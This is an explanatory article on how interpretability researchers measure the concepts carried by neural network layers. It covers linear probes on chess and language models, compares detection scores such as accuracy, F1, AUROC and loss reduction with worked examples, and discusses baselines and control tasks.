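# Measuring how rich in concepts a neural network's representations are

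## Concepts, activations and probes

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Training, not a programmer, determines how the network computes these numbers, so nobody knows in advance what they represent. Interpretability research tries to find out. One common method takes a property that people already have a name for, such as "White has a bishop pair" in chess, and measures how well a simple statistical model can predict it from the intermediate numbers.

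Researchers often repeat the measurement for dozens or hundreds of properties and then combine the results into one figure for the whole network. This figure measures conceptual richness, which is how much of a stated list of concepts the network's internal numbers carry. The term has no standard definition. Studies differ in which concepts they list, how they score each one and how they combine the scores, so a richness figure can only be interpreted alongside the list and formula used to produce it.

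### Layers and activations in a chess network

Chess is a convenient example because a short program can decide whether a position has a given property. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined the network inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without training on human games. AlphaZero also searches ahead through possible moves, but they studied only the network.

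The network receives a position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8, with one number per square. One grid has a 1 wherever the side to move has a pawn, another does the same for its knights, and so on. Further grids record castling rights, move counters and the seven preceding positions. The network then passes this stack through twenty layers in sequence (strictly, each is a block of smaller layers). Each layer turns the numbers it receives into 256 new 8 by 8 grids. These 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers are the layer's activations for that position. The activations change with the position, while the network's parameters stay the same.

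After the twentieth layer, the network splits into two short branches. One outputs the evaluation, a single number for the expected result of the game. The other outputs a probability for every possible next move.

A layer's activations can be thought of as the coordinates of a point in space. If a layer had only two activations, each chess position would be a dot on a sheet of paper. The same geometry applies to a layer with 16,384 activations, though nobody can draw it. Looking for a concept means testing whether the points for positions that have it lie apart from the points for positions that lack it.

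### Turning a concept into labelled examples

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any user-specified function that maps the network's input to a number. The function for the bishop pair returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values, such as a score for how freely one side's pieces can move. The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function, and programmed another 116 themselves, covering features such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

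Outside games, such a rule is usually unavailable. Nobody can write down a function from pixels to "stripes", for example. People can instead collect pictures with stripes (such as zebras) and pictures without (such as cows), and use the two sets to represent the concept, as *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) does. Whether the concept is defined by a rule or by examples, the experiment works with a vector that has one entry per sample, giving the concept's presence or strength in that sample. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses this notation.

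*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept more broadly, as any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people could describe it. Networks may well contain many concepts that people could not describe. A method that needs labelled examples cannot test for these, so a richness score built on such examples covers only human concepts.

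### How probing works

A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict a concept from one layer's activations. For example, a probe could predict the bishop pair from layer 10's activations.

Probing starts with collecting activations. McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, ran every position through the network, and stored the activations with the value of each concept. They removed duplicate positions so that a probe couldn't succeed on the test data by memorizing positions from the training data. For yes/no concepts, they also balanced the data so that half the positions had the concept. Otherwise, a probe for a rare concept could reach 95% accuracy by always predicting "no".

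The next step is to split the data into one set for training the probe, a validation set for tuning it, and a third set that stays unused until the end. For concepts with a range of values, these sets had 100,000, 30,000 and 30,000 positions. Rare yes/no concepts had less data after balancing, with as few as 50,363 training positions.

The probe itself is about as simple as a model can be. It multiplies each of the 16,384 activations by a weight, adds everything up with a constant, and squashes the total into a probability:

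p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels, while the chess network stays frozen. Because 16,384 weights can fit a lot of noise, training also penalises the sum of their absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. The strength of the penalty is chosen using the validation set.

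The probe is kept weak so that it has to rely on what the layer already represents in an easily readable form. A powerful probe could work out the bishop pair itself from the locations of the pieces, so its success would be evidence about the probe rather than the layer.

Last, the probe predicts the concept on the test positions, which were not used to train or tune it. Its accuracy on these positions is used to compute a detection score. Researchers then repeat the procedure for each remaining concept and layer. To study how knowledge develops as the network trains, they also repeat it on copies of the network saved at different points in training.

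Other studies use different networks, concepts and sources of positions. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained networks on miniature boards of 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 squares. No archive of games exists for these boards, so they had saved copies of their networks play one another, with some randomness in the choice of moves, until they had 250,000 positions with each concept and 250,000 without. They held back 20% for testing. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, probed Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human player of a given rating would make. They used 172 yes/no concepts and averaged the activations across the board to get 1,024 numbers per position. The source of the positions matters because a probe's accuracy applies to the kind of position it was tested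 on. Accuracy on grandmaster games may not carry over to self-play between half-trained networks.

### Units, directions and regions

A probe that adds up weighted activations relies on an assumption about where the network represents a concept. The strictest assumption is that a single unit represents it, meaning one activation, or one grid of activations, that rises when the concept is present. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 for image classifiers, is the best-known test of this assumption. They took images in which annotators had outlined every instance of a concept, such as airplanes, and measured how much the outlines overlapped with the area where a given unit responded most strongly.

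Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examined the evidence that single units detect concepts and found it unconvincing. Even the best units shown overlapped with their concept by only about 30% (shared area divided by combined area), and the cutoff for counting a unit as a detector was 4%. In one network, up to 37 different units matched "airplane". Some units also respond to a mix of apparently unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A few single units may still detect one concept cleanly, but counting them will probably miss most of the information in a network's activations.

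A looser assumption is that the concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many activations. The probe above finds one. It draws a flat boundary between the points that have the concept and the points that lack it, and its weight list w gives the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Kim and colleagues, who made the method popular in 2018, called this a concept activation vector. A single unit is the special case in which all the weight falls on one activation. However, the direction a probe finds is not unique. If a probe classifies sentiment with 95% accuracy, many other directions may do about as well, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

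A flat boundary can also fail to separate examples of a concept from the rest. Crabbé and van der Schaar imagine a classifier that places tigers, lions, zebras and cows in four clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can classify all four animals. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, and the best one gets only three of the four clusters right. Tigers and zebras still have their own clusters, so it would be odd to conclude that the network doesn't distinguish striped animals from plain ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore allow the boundary to curve, using a classifier that classifies a point by its closeness to labelled examples. They call the region it assigns to the concept a concept activation region.

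The same network can look poor in concepts if we count only those represented by single units, and much richer if we also count those represented by regions of activation space. But a probe with a boundary flexible enough to pick out such regions may learn the concept itself rather than detect one the network already represents. Most studies that compare networks by probing treat concepts as directions in activation space.

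All of these methods require someone to choose a concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It does this "without a predefined property list", in the words of a survey of such methods in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Someone then has to look at the inputs that activate each feature and decide which concept, if any, it matches.

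### Contained, decodable, used

A successful probe for the bishop pair invites three different claims, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The *input contains* the concept before any training, because the label is a function of the board. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that computation on the board can preserve or lose information about the concept but cannot add any. McGrath and colleagues compare this to scrambling or encrypting an image's pixels, which keeps all the information but leaves people unable to read it.

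A probe can *decode* the concept from a layer when the layer holds the information in a format that a simple model can read. Probing measures this property, which can be present in one layer and absent in the next. In AlphaZero's trained network, probe accuracy for the difference in piece count peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. Probing alone cannot show whether the later layers discarded the information after using it or kept it in a form that a flat boundary cannot pick out.

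A network *uses* a concept if its output depends on the stored concept, so that altering the stored concept would change the output. Probing cannot establish this because it doesn't alter the network. Barez and colleagues therefore classify probes and concept vectors as correlational evidence unless an intervention backs them up. Freiesleben includes use in the definition of representation: a part of a model represents a concept only if it activates together with the concept and if removing or altering that part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. A good probe shows only the first of these conditions. The second matters in practice, since Jiao and colleagues found that probe accuracy was almost the same in settings where Maia-2 blundered as in settings where it found the best move.

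### Which concept did the examples test?

Philosophers of science have questioned even the modest claim that a concept is decodable. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, starts from the old distinction between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its meaning. Concept detection works from a sample of the extension, and any such sample fits more than one meaning. In Freiesleben's example, if basketballs are the only orange objects in the data, a probe trained to find "basketball" may have found "orange" instead.

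Testing a probe on unseen images does not show whether it detects basketballs or the color orange, because those images come from the same pool, where the basketballs are also orange. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in chess. Their test sets show that what the probe detects carries over to new positions, but not whether it is the concept itself or something correlated with it.

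Räz offers two partial remedies. The first, called robustness analysis, is to combine methods with different weaknesses. For example, a concept vector depends on the choice of examples, while feature visualisation, which constructs an input that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible, depends on an optimisation procedure. If both point to the same concept, confidence should increase, though Räz grants that agreement among imperfect methods is never proof. The second is synthetic data whose makers control and label the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes. Such data could include blue basketballs and orange traffic cones, which would quickly settle Freiesleben's case.

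Chess looks well suited to the second remedy, since a rule can label any position an experimenter constructs. But some concepts can't be varied independently, even in chess. If a queen is shielding its own king from an attacker, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king, so an experimenter can't make "the queen can be captured" false without making "in check" true. Probing can still work despite this objection, in chess and elsewhere, but a score for "basketball" is, strictly, a score for whatever separates the two sets of examples.

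### Why anyone wants a single figure

Probing produces a lot of numbers. Jiao and colleagues trained a probe for each of 172 concepts, at 2 places in the network and under 11 skill settings, for a total of 3,784 probes for one model. Comparing how many concepts two networks carry requires summarizing such results in fewer numbers.

People want to make several kinds of comparison. Hammersborg and Strümke followed their miniature-chess networks through training to see when concepts appear, and with only four concepts they could plot each one. Bau and colleagues compared architectures and reported that deeper and wider image networks had more concepts in single units. Training objectives can also be compared, for example to test whether a network that learns to predict human moves ends up with more human concepts than one that learns only to win. Pont and Garth altered a student network so that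 its concepts matched those of a teacher network, and then had to show that the student's concepts had become easier to recover.

For Maia-2, the single figure was the plain mean of accuracy over all 172 concepts, which was 96.0% after the first of the network's two main blocks and 95.9% after the second. A mean can stay the same while accuracy on individual concepts rises and falls, so Jiao and colleagues also measured how much each concept's accuracy varied between skill settings. The average standard deviation was 0.57 percentage points.

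## The detection score of a single concept

An average accuracy of 96%, like Maia-2's, is hard to judge without knowing how common the concepts are, because a classifier that always answers "no" is highly accurate on rare ones. Several scores account for this in different ways, and which of two concepts appears easier to read from a network can depend on the score used.

They can be compared on an example test set of 10,000 inputs, of which 500 (5%) have concept A. A probe finds 400 of the 500 and misses 100. It gives 475 false alarms among the 9,500 inputs without the concept and correctly classifies the other 9,025 as negative.

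### Accuracy and guessing

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which here is (400 + 9,025) / 10,000 = 94.25%. A probe that always answered "no" would score higher, at 95%, even though it would have learned nothing and this probe finds four fifths of the cases of a rare concept.

The usual remedy is to measure accuracy relative to guessing. If the best constant guess has accuracy g, then

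corrected accuracy = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g).

Guessing now scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The example probe gets (0.9425 − 0.95) / 0.05 = −0.15. When exactly half the test inputs have the concept, g is 0.5 and the formula becomes 2 × accuracy − 1. McGrath and colleagues and Hammersborg and Strümke both use this simpler version, on balanced data. (Both papers misprint it. The first leaves out the division by the number of positions, and the second's version would give a perfect probe −1. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.)

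Hammersborg and Strümke also ran their procedure on a data set with random concept labels and got approximately 0 in every layer. Random labels have no pattern that carries over to new positions, so a clearly positive score would have pointed to a fault, such as test positions leaking into the training data. McGrath and colleagues included a similar control for graded concepts, using random numbers as the target. But even a very powerful probe would pass this check, so it doesn't show that a high score on a real concept comes from the network rather than the probe. Selectivity, which compares accuracy on the concept with accuracy on a control task, addresses that problem.

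### Precision, recall and F1

The 9,025 easy rejections dominate the accuracy of the example probe. F1 ignores them. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right (400 / 875 = 46%), with recall, the share of concept cases that the probe finds (400 / 500 = 80%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

That gives 800 / 1,375 = 0.58. F1 measures how closely the set of inputs the probe picks out matches the set that has the concept, so both missed examples and false positives lower it. "Detection" sometimes has a weaker meaning. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a group of units detects a concept if it responds to essentially all the concept's examples, whatever else it responds to. By that definition, a unit that is always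 on detects every concept. If the group also responds to nothing else, they call it separation. In their experiments, they measured the match with F1.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how well 18 scores can tell correct labels from damaged ones. For units whose concept they knew, they either deleted a random half of the positive labels or added enough false ones to double the number. A good score should fall in both cases. F1 fell for 94% of units after deletions and nearly all after additions, while accuracy fell for only 24% and 70%. Rare concepts caused most of the failures, because the many inputs that neither have the concept nor activate the unit dominate the score.

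F1 is also flawed because guessing scores higher when a concept is more common. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.10 for a concept present in 5% of inputs and 0.67 for one present in half. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) found the same effect with random predictions, whose F1 rose from about 0.5 on balanced data to about 0.7 when nearly all inputs were positive. An F1 of 0.6 can therefore be a strong result for a rare concept but worse than guessing for a common one.

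### Area under the ROC curve

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on choosing one cutoff to turn the probe's output into "yes" or "no", as accuracy and F1 do. The curve plots the share of inputs with the concept that the probe detects against the share of inputs without it that the probe wrongly flags, as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept gets a higher output than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. Random outputs give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

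If the example probe outputs only 1 or 0, it orders a random pair correctly with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and ties with probability 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.23. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.76 + 0.23/2 = 0.875.

AUROC does not depend on the share of inputs that contain the concept. This makes it convenient for comparing concepts of different frequency, but it can hide how a probe would perform in practice. If the concept were present in only 1% of inputs, the same probe would still have an AUROC of 0.875, but only 14% of its positive predictions would be correct.

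In the label-damage tests, AUROC computed as in probing fell for only 53% of units after deletions, because deleting labels for a rare concept barely changes it. If a unit responds perfectly to a concept present in 1% of inputs, deleting half the labels lowers AUROC by less than 0.003, while F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on AUROC alone. That seems right for finding a unit's best name, since "dog" and "black dog" would score almost the same. This insensitivity matters less for a probe trained on a fixed concept with trustworthy labels.

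The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a common alternative for rare concepts, and it passed both tests. However, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC isn't generally better on imbalanced data, and show that it can favour improvements in groups of inputs where positives are more frequent. Like F1's, its baseline also changes with the proportion of positives, since a random ranking scores roughly that proportion.

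### Graded concepts and prediction loss

For a concept with a range of values, such as piece mobility, there are no hits to count. McGrath and colleagues use the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)².

Here c is the true value for a test position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average true value. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average, and it can be negative on test data. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an R² above 0.75 after ten layers of AlphaZero's network, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps.

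An R² below 1 has several possible causes. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that represents a capturable queen by marking its square on a grid. The penalty on weights could push a probe to read only the squares where queens are most often vulnerable, so it would miss some cases even though the network represents all of them. Errors can also reflect a difference between the network and the definition of the concept. In 12 of the worst predictions of Stockfish's evaluation, the probe rated the position as much better for White than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's search handles such exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them.

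Pont and Garth use a score that covers both yes/no and graded concepts. Choose a loss, meaning a penalty for wrong predictions. Let L₀ be the average loss of the best constant guess, which ignores the network, and L* the average loss of the fitted probe. The score is

m = L₀ − L*, or in normalised form m / L₀.

The normalised score is the fraction by which the probe reduces L₀, the loss of the constant guess. With squared error as the loss, it is a form of R². For yes/no concepts the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the concept is present and −ln(1 − p) when it is absent, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the concept being present. L₀ then measures how uncertain the label is without the activations.

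For concept A, the best constant guess is p = 0.05, with a loss of 0.1985. If the probe attaches the correct probability to each of its two answers, 400 / 875 = 0.457 to "yes" and 100 / 9,125 = 0.011 to "no", its average loss is 0.1154. So m is 0.083, and the normalised score is 0.083 / 0.1985 = 0.42. Unlike accuracy and F1, this score would penalise a confidently wrong probe, because the loss −ln p grows without limit as p, here the probability given to the true answer, approaches 0.

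In Pont and Garth's formula, L* is the lowest loss the probe can reach on the samples used to fit it. That works for editing representations, which is their purpose, but it inflates the scores of large layers. A least-squares probe with d activations and N training examples gets an R² of about d / N even on random labels, so 128 activations and 1,000 examples give about 0.13. For a detection score, L* must be measured on unseen data, as in the held-out R² they report for their student networks.

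### Two concepts in opposite orders

A second concept, B, is present in 5,000 of 10,000 inputs. Its probe detects 4,000 of them and raises 1,000 false alarms. Both probes detect their concept in 80% of the inputs that contain it, but A's probe raises false alarms on 5% of the remaining inputs and B's on 20%. The middle column of the table shows the results for A's probe on a balanced test set, made by randomly discarding 9,000 inputs without concept A.

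| Score | A, 5% of inputs | A, balanced to 50% | B, 50% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Corrected accuracy | −0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy reduction, m | 0.083 | 0.332 | 0.193 |
| Cross-entropy reduction, normalised | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Squared-error reduction, normalised (R²) | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

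On the original data, A scores higher than B on accuracy, AUROC and normalised cross-entropy, but lower on corrected accuracy, F1, unnormalised cross-entropy and R². Even the two normalised loss reductions, normalised cross-entropy and R², rank the concepts differently. Pont and Garth describe cross-entropy and squared error as different measures of how well a concept can be recovered, and here the choice between them determines which concept ranks higher. Without normalisation, a rare concept is at a disadvantage because m can never exceed L₀, which is 0.20 for A and 0.69 for B.

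The table also shows a problem with mixing yes/no and graded concepts. McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy so that they can compare it directly with R². The two measures share the endpoints 0 and 1 but differ in between. The same answers give B's probe a corrected accuracy of 0.60 and an R² of 0.36. So a yes/no concept and a graded concept that both score 0.6 are not equally well represented in any obvious sense.

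### What balancing changes

After balancing, A is ahead on every score in the table, because its probe finds the same share of cases with fewer false alarms. Balancing removes the effect of how common each concept is, so the scores measure how well the probe can tell the two kinds of input apart. This is usually the right thing to measure when comparing networks, particularly if their test positions come from different sources, such as human games and self-play.

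It is the wrong question for anyone who wants to use the probe. A's precision is 94% on the balanced set and 46% on the original one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding and controlling concepts in language models, therefore calculates F1 twice, once with half the texts positive and once with about 1% positive, after adding 3,600 negatives. The methods ranked in much the same order both times, though two of the weaker ones scored substantially worse with the extra negatives.

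Whether to balance the training data is a separate decision. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam from 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best probes, using 1,750 negatives instead of as many negatives as positives raised AUROC by 0.045 on average. The gain disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. They tested every probe on a balanced set, so the training imbalance didn't distort the scores.

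Training on balanced data and testing on natural data distorts loss reduction. The probe learns probabilities that suit a concept present half the time, so it greatly overestimates the probability of rare concepts, and its loss can exceed that of a constant guess. The standard correction for a logistic probe is to add ln(π / (1 − π)) to the constant b, where π is the true share of inputs with the concept. For A, this lowers b by 2.94. The correction leaves AUROC unchanged because it shifts every input's score equally.

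### Scoring whole texts

A chess network produces one set of activations per position, but a language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one set per token. A probe therefore gives many scores for each text, and these have to be combined because the text has only one label.

Wu and colleagues define their detection task as follows. They took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of an existing SAE, and had a language model write responses that include each concept. The negative examples were ordinary responses to other instructions. The test set also contained harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. If s₁, …, sₙ are the detection scores of a text's n tokens, the score of the text is

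s(text) = max(s₁, …, sₙ).

This is max-pooling, so one strongly matching token is enough to give a text a high score. (The paper's results section describes taking the mean instead.) Each concept's AUROC is computed from these text scores.

Linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.940 across concepts and four layers of two Gemma models. The direction from the average negative activation to the average positive one did equally well, at 0.942. Single SAE features reached 0.695 when chosen by their existing labels and 0.917 when chosen using the training examples. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) later reached 0.937 at one of the four layers by using labelled examples to select an entry from another dictionary built without labels. But a classifier using only word counts, not the model's activations, reached 0.914. Most of what the task measures is available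 from vocabulary alone, so a high score here is weak evidence of a rich representation.

The best way to combine tokens seems to depend on the concept:

- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared max-pooling with using only the last token, which can draw on the whole preceding text. Max-pooling was worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. The directions had been fitted at the last token, though, which favours reading them there.
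- *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for environmental content and max-pooling best for social and governance content. Its explanation is that max-pooling may pick up signals present in only a few tokens.
- *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 ways of combining tokens, including averages over named entities only.

Differences of this size are large enough to reverse a comparison between two networks, so both need the same rule.

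Max-pooling is also part of a quite different score. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used matrix factorisation to find groups of neurons that are active together, without concept labels. A language model described what each group responds to, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations. Averaging over each set of five gives the score

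S = log(ā_activating / ā_neutral).

A score of 0 means the two averages are equal, and more than 75% of the features scored above 0 across the layers and models tested. S has no upper limit and does not reflect how spread out the individual scores are. For example, if activating sentences average 0.30 and neutral ones 0.20, S = ln 1.5 = 0.41. If every activating sentence scored 0.30 and every neutral one 0.20, the feature would separate them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If one activating sentence scored 0.70 and all nine other sentences scored 0.20, S would be the same but AUROC would be only 0.6. S also depends on the quality of the feature's description, so a low value can mean a poor feature or a good feature with a poor description.

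### Sampling error

A score from a finite test set is an estimate. For accuracy a on n independent test examples, the standard error is √(a(1 − a) / n), and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. The corrected score, 2 × accuracy − 1, has twice the standard error of the accuracy. Hammersborg and Strümke had 100,000 validation positions, so with random labels their corrected score should fall within about 0.006 of 0.

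For rare concepts, the total number of examples is a misleading guide to how precise a score is. A's accuracy has a standard error of 0.002, but its recall depends on only 500 inputs and has an error of 0.018. Its F1 has an error of about 0.016. For AUROC, the standard error is at most √(AUROC × (1 − AUROC) / k), where k is the smaller of the number of positives and the number of negatives. With about 36 of each, as in AxBench, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of up to 0.04. A gap of 0.05 between two individual concepts could therefore easily be due to chance, although an average over 500 concepts is much more stable. With very few positives, even random guesses can score well by luck. In the simulations of *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, they could reach an AUROC of about 0.75.

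The simplest way to estimate the standard error of R², loss reduction or the log-ratio score is the bootstrap. It draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this about a thousand times. The spread of the resulting scores estimates the standard error. If several test positions come from the same game, the bootstrap should draw whole games instead, because neighbouring positions are too similar to count as independent evidence.

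All these errors are calculated for a fixed probe. A different training sample would give a different probe, and this matters most when there are few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore reshuffled the data and retrained most of their probes ten times.

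## How much of the score is due to the network

A layer in a chess network could copy the network's 119 input grids without computing anything from them. The grids give the location of every piece, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the bishop pair, forks, pins and any other concept that a program can compute from a position. Every detection score would be close to 1, and the layer would look as rich in concepts as any layer could be. Even a linear probe would do perfectly on some concepts, such as the difference in piece count, which is a weighted sum of the input numbers.

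A detection score therefore depends on both the probe and the network. Researchers have several corrections for trying to separate the two effects, but these sometimes give different answers about which of two layers represents a concept better.

### Information and usable information

The standard measure of how much the activations Z reveal about a concept C is their mutual information:

I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z).

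H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept's label before seeing the activations, and H(C | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that has seen them. If X is the input, the data processing inequality is I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into an objection to probing itself. They studied BERT, a language model whose activations for each word depend on the whole sentence. Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its activations. The inequality then holds in both directions, so I(C; Z) = I(C; X). The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also covers a network with random weights, as long as different inputs produce different activations. For any given concept, an ideal probe would give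 all these networks the same score, so comparing them would be pointless.

The usual reply is that an ideal probe is the wrong instrument. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a limited observer. Choose a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(C) be the lowest average loss (−ln p) that a predictor in V can reach without the activations, and H_V(C | Z) the lowest it can reach with them. The usable information is

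I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, this is the cross-entropy reduction m = L₀ − L* that Pont and Garth use. Unnormalised R² is another special case.

Xu and colleagues, like McGrath and colleagues, use encryption as an example. An encrypted message holds almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the cipher, so decrypting it increases the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because decryption only makes existing information easier to use. Similarly, a trained layer can make information already in its input easier for a linear probe to use.

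Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. Estimates of mutual information are unreliable for data with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simple enough V, the error in estimating usable information shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples.

This answers the objection but doesn't yet deal with the copying layer. A linear probe extracts exactly as much from that layer as from the raw input, which can be a lot. Researchers therefore need a baseline to measure what the network has added.

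### Baselines from untrained networks and from the input

One baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Researchers train the same kind of probe on its activations and subtract that probe's score from the original one.

A layer with random weights can score almost as well as a trained one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used linear probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, in ELMo, an early language model with two layers that take account of a word's context. The probes reached 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on a layer with random weights, so training the layers added less than one percentage point. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found larger gaps on some other tasks. When the task was to classify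 phrases, for example as noun phrases, the first layer reached 86.4% and a random one 77.6%. Both studies kept ELMo's trained representations of individual words and randomised only the layers above them, so their baselines still include some learned knowledge.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, found that subtracting this baseline for Stockfish's neural network did not make probe accuracy a better guide to how much a concept mattered for playing strength, but they tested only six concepts.

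The other comparison is with a predictor trained on the input itself, or on a simple summary of it. By this standard the copying layer scores 0, as it should. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Pythia-410M, a small language model, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. The sentences were difficult because at least one noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. The probes reached about 93%. Always guessing the more common answer gives 66.9%, but a rule that looks only at the last word before the verb gives 84.7%. That one word accounts for about two thirds of the probes' advantage over guessing. The word-count classifier that nearly matched the probes in AxBench is a baseline of the same kind.

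The result depends heavily on which summary of the input is used as the baseline. Pimentel and colleagues measured how much BERT's activations reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word alone reveals. For English, the initial uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits. A powerful probe reduced it to 0.23 bits using BERT and to 0.39 bits using fastText, which represents each word by the same list of numbers in every context. BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. When the baseline instead started from an arbitrary code for each word, 0.64 bits of uncertainty remained, and BERT's gain rose to 11.4%.

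BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Turkish its gain was −4.2%. Ideal probes could not produce a negative gain, because BERT's activations also identify the word, so the probes evidently failed to extract all the information in those activations with the available training data. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but by no more than about 12%.

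Subtracting a baseline can also hide what a layer adds. Suppose a concept C has an uncertainty of 0.69. A probe on the input removes 0.30 of it, a probe on the layer also removes 0.30, and a probe on both removes 0.50. Subtraction scores the layer 0, even though the layer supplies 0.20 that the input probe could not extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this addition. It trains one probe on the baseline B with zeros in place of the activations Z, trains another on B and Z together, and reports H_V(C | B) − H_V(C | B, Z). This formula is better than subtraction for measuring what the network has contributed.

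### Control tasks and selectivity

These baselines keep the concept and change the probe's input. Hewitt and Liang instead keep the input and change the concept, because they were worried about memorization. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that can identify individual words and so can learn that "walk" is usually a verb. The probe will then be right most of the time, even if the layer represents nothing about the word's role in the sentence.

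Their remedy is a control task that a probe can only solve by memorizing:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping the tags about as frequent as in the real data.
2. Label every occurrence of a word with its random tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these labels.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy of the real probe. The difference is the selectivity.

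Unlike the random labels in Hammersborg and Strümke's chess check, these labels carry over from training to test because each word keeps its tag. A probe with enough capacity can therefore predict them well.

A neural probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random tags. The linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The neural probe's extra 0.1 points on the real tags are therefore weak evidence that the network layer contains something the linear probe missed. Cutting the probe's hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and barely reduced it on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the large neural probe had a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it was slightly more accurate on the arbitrary control rule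 than on the real task.

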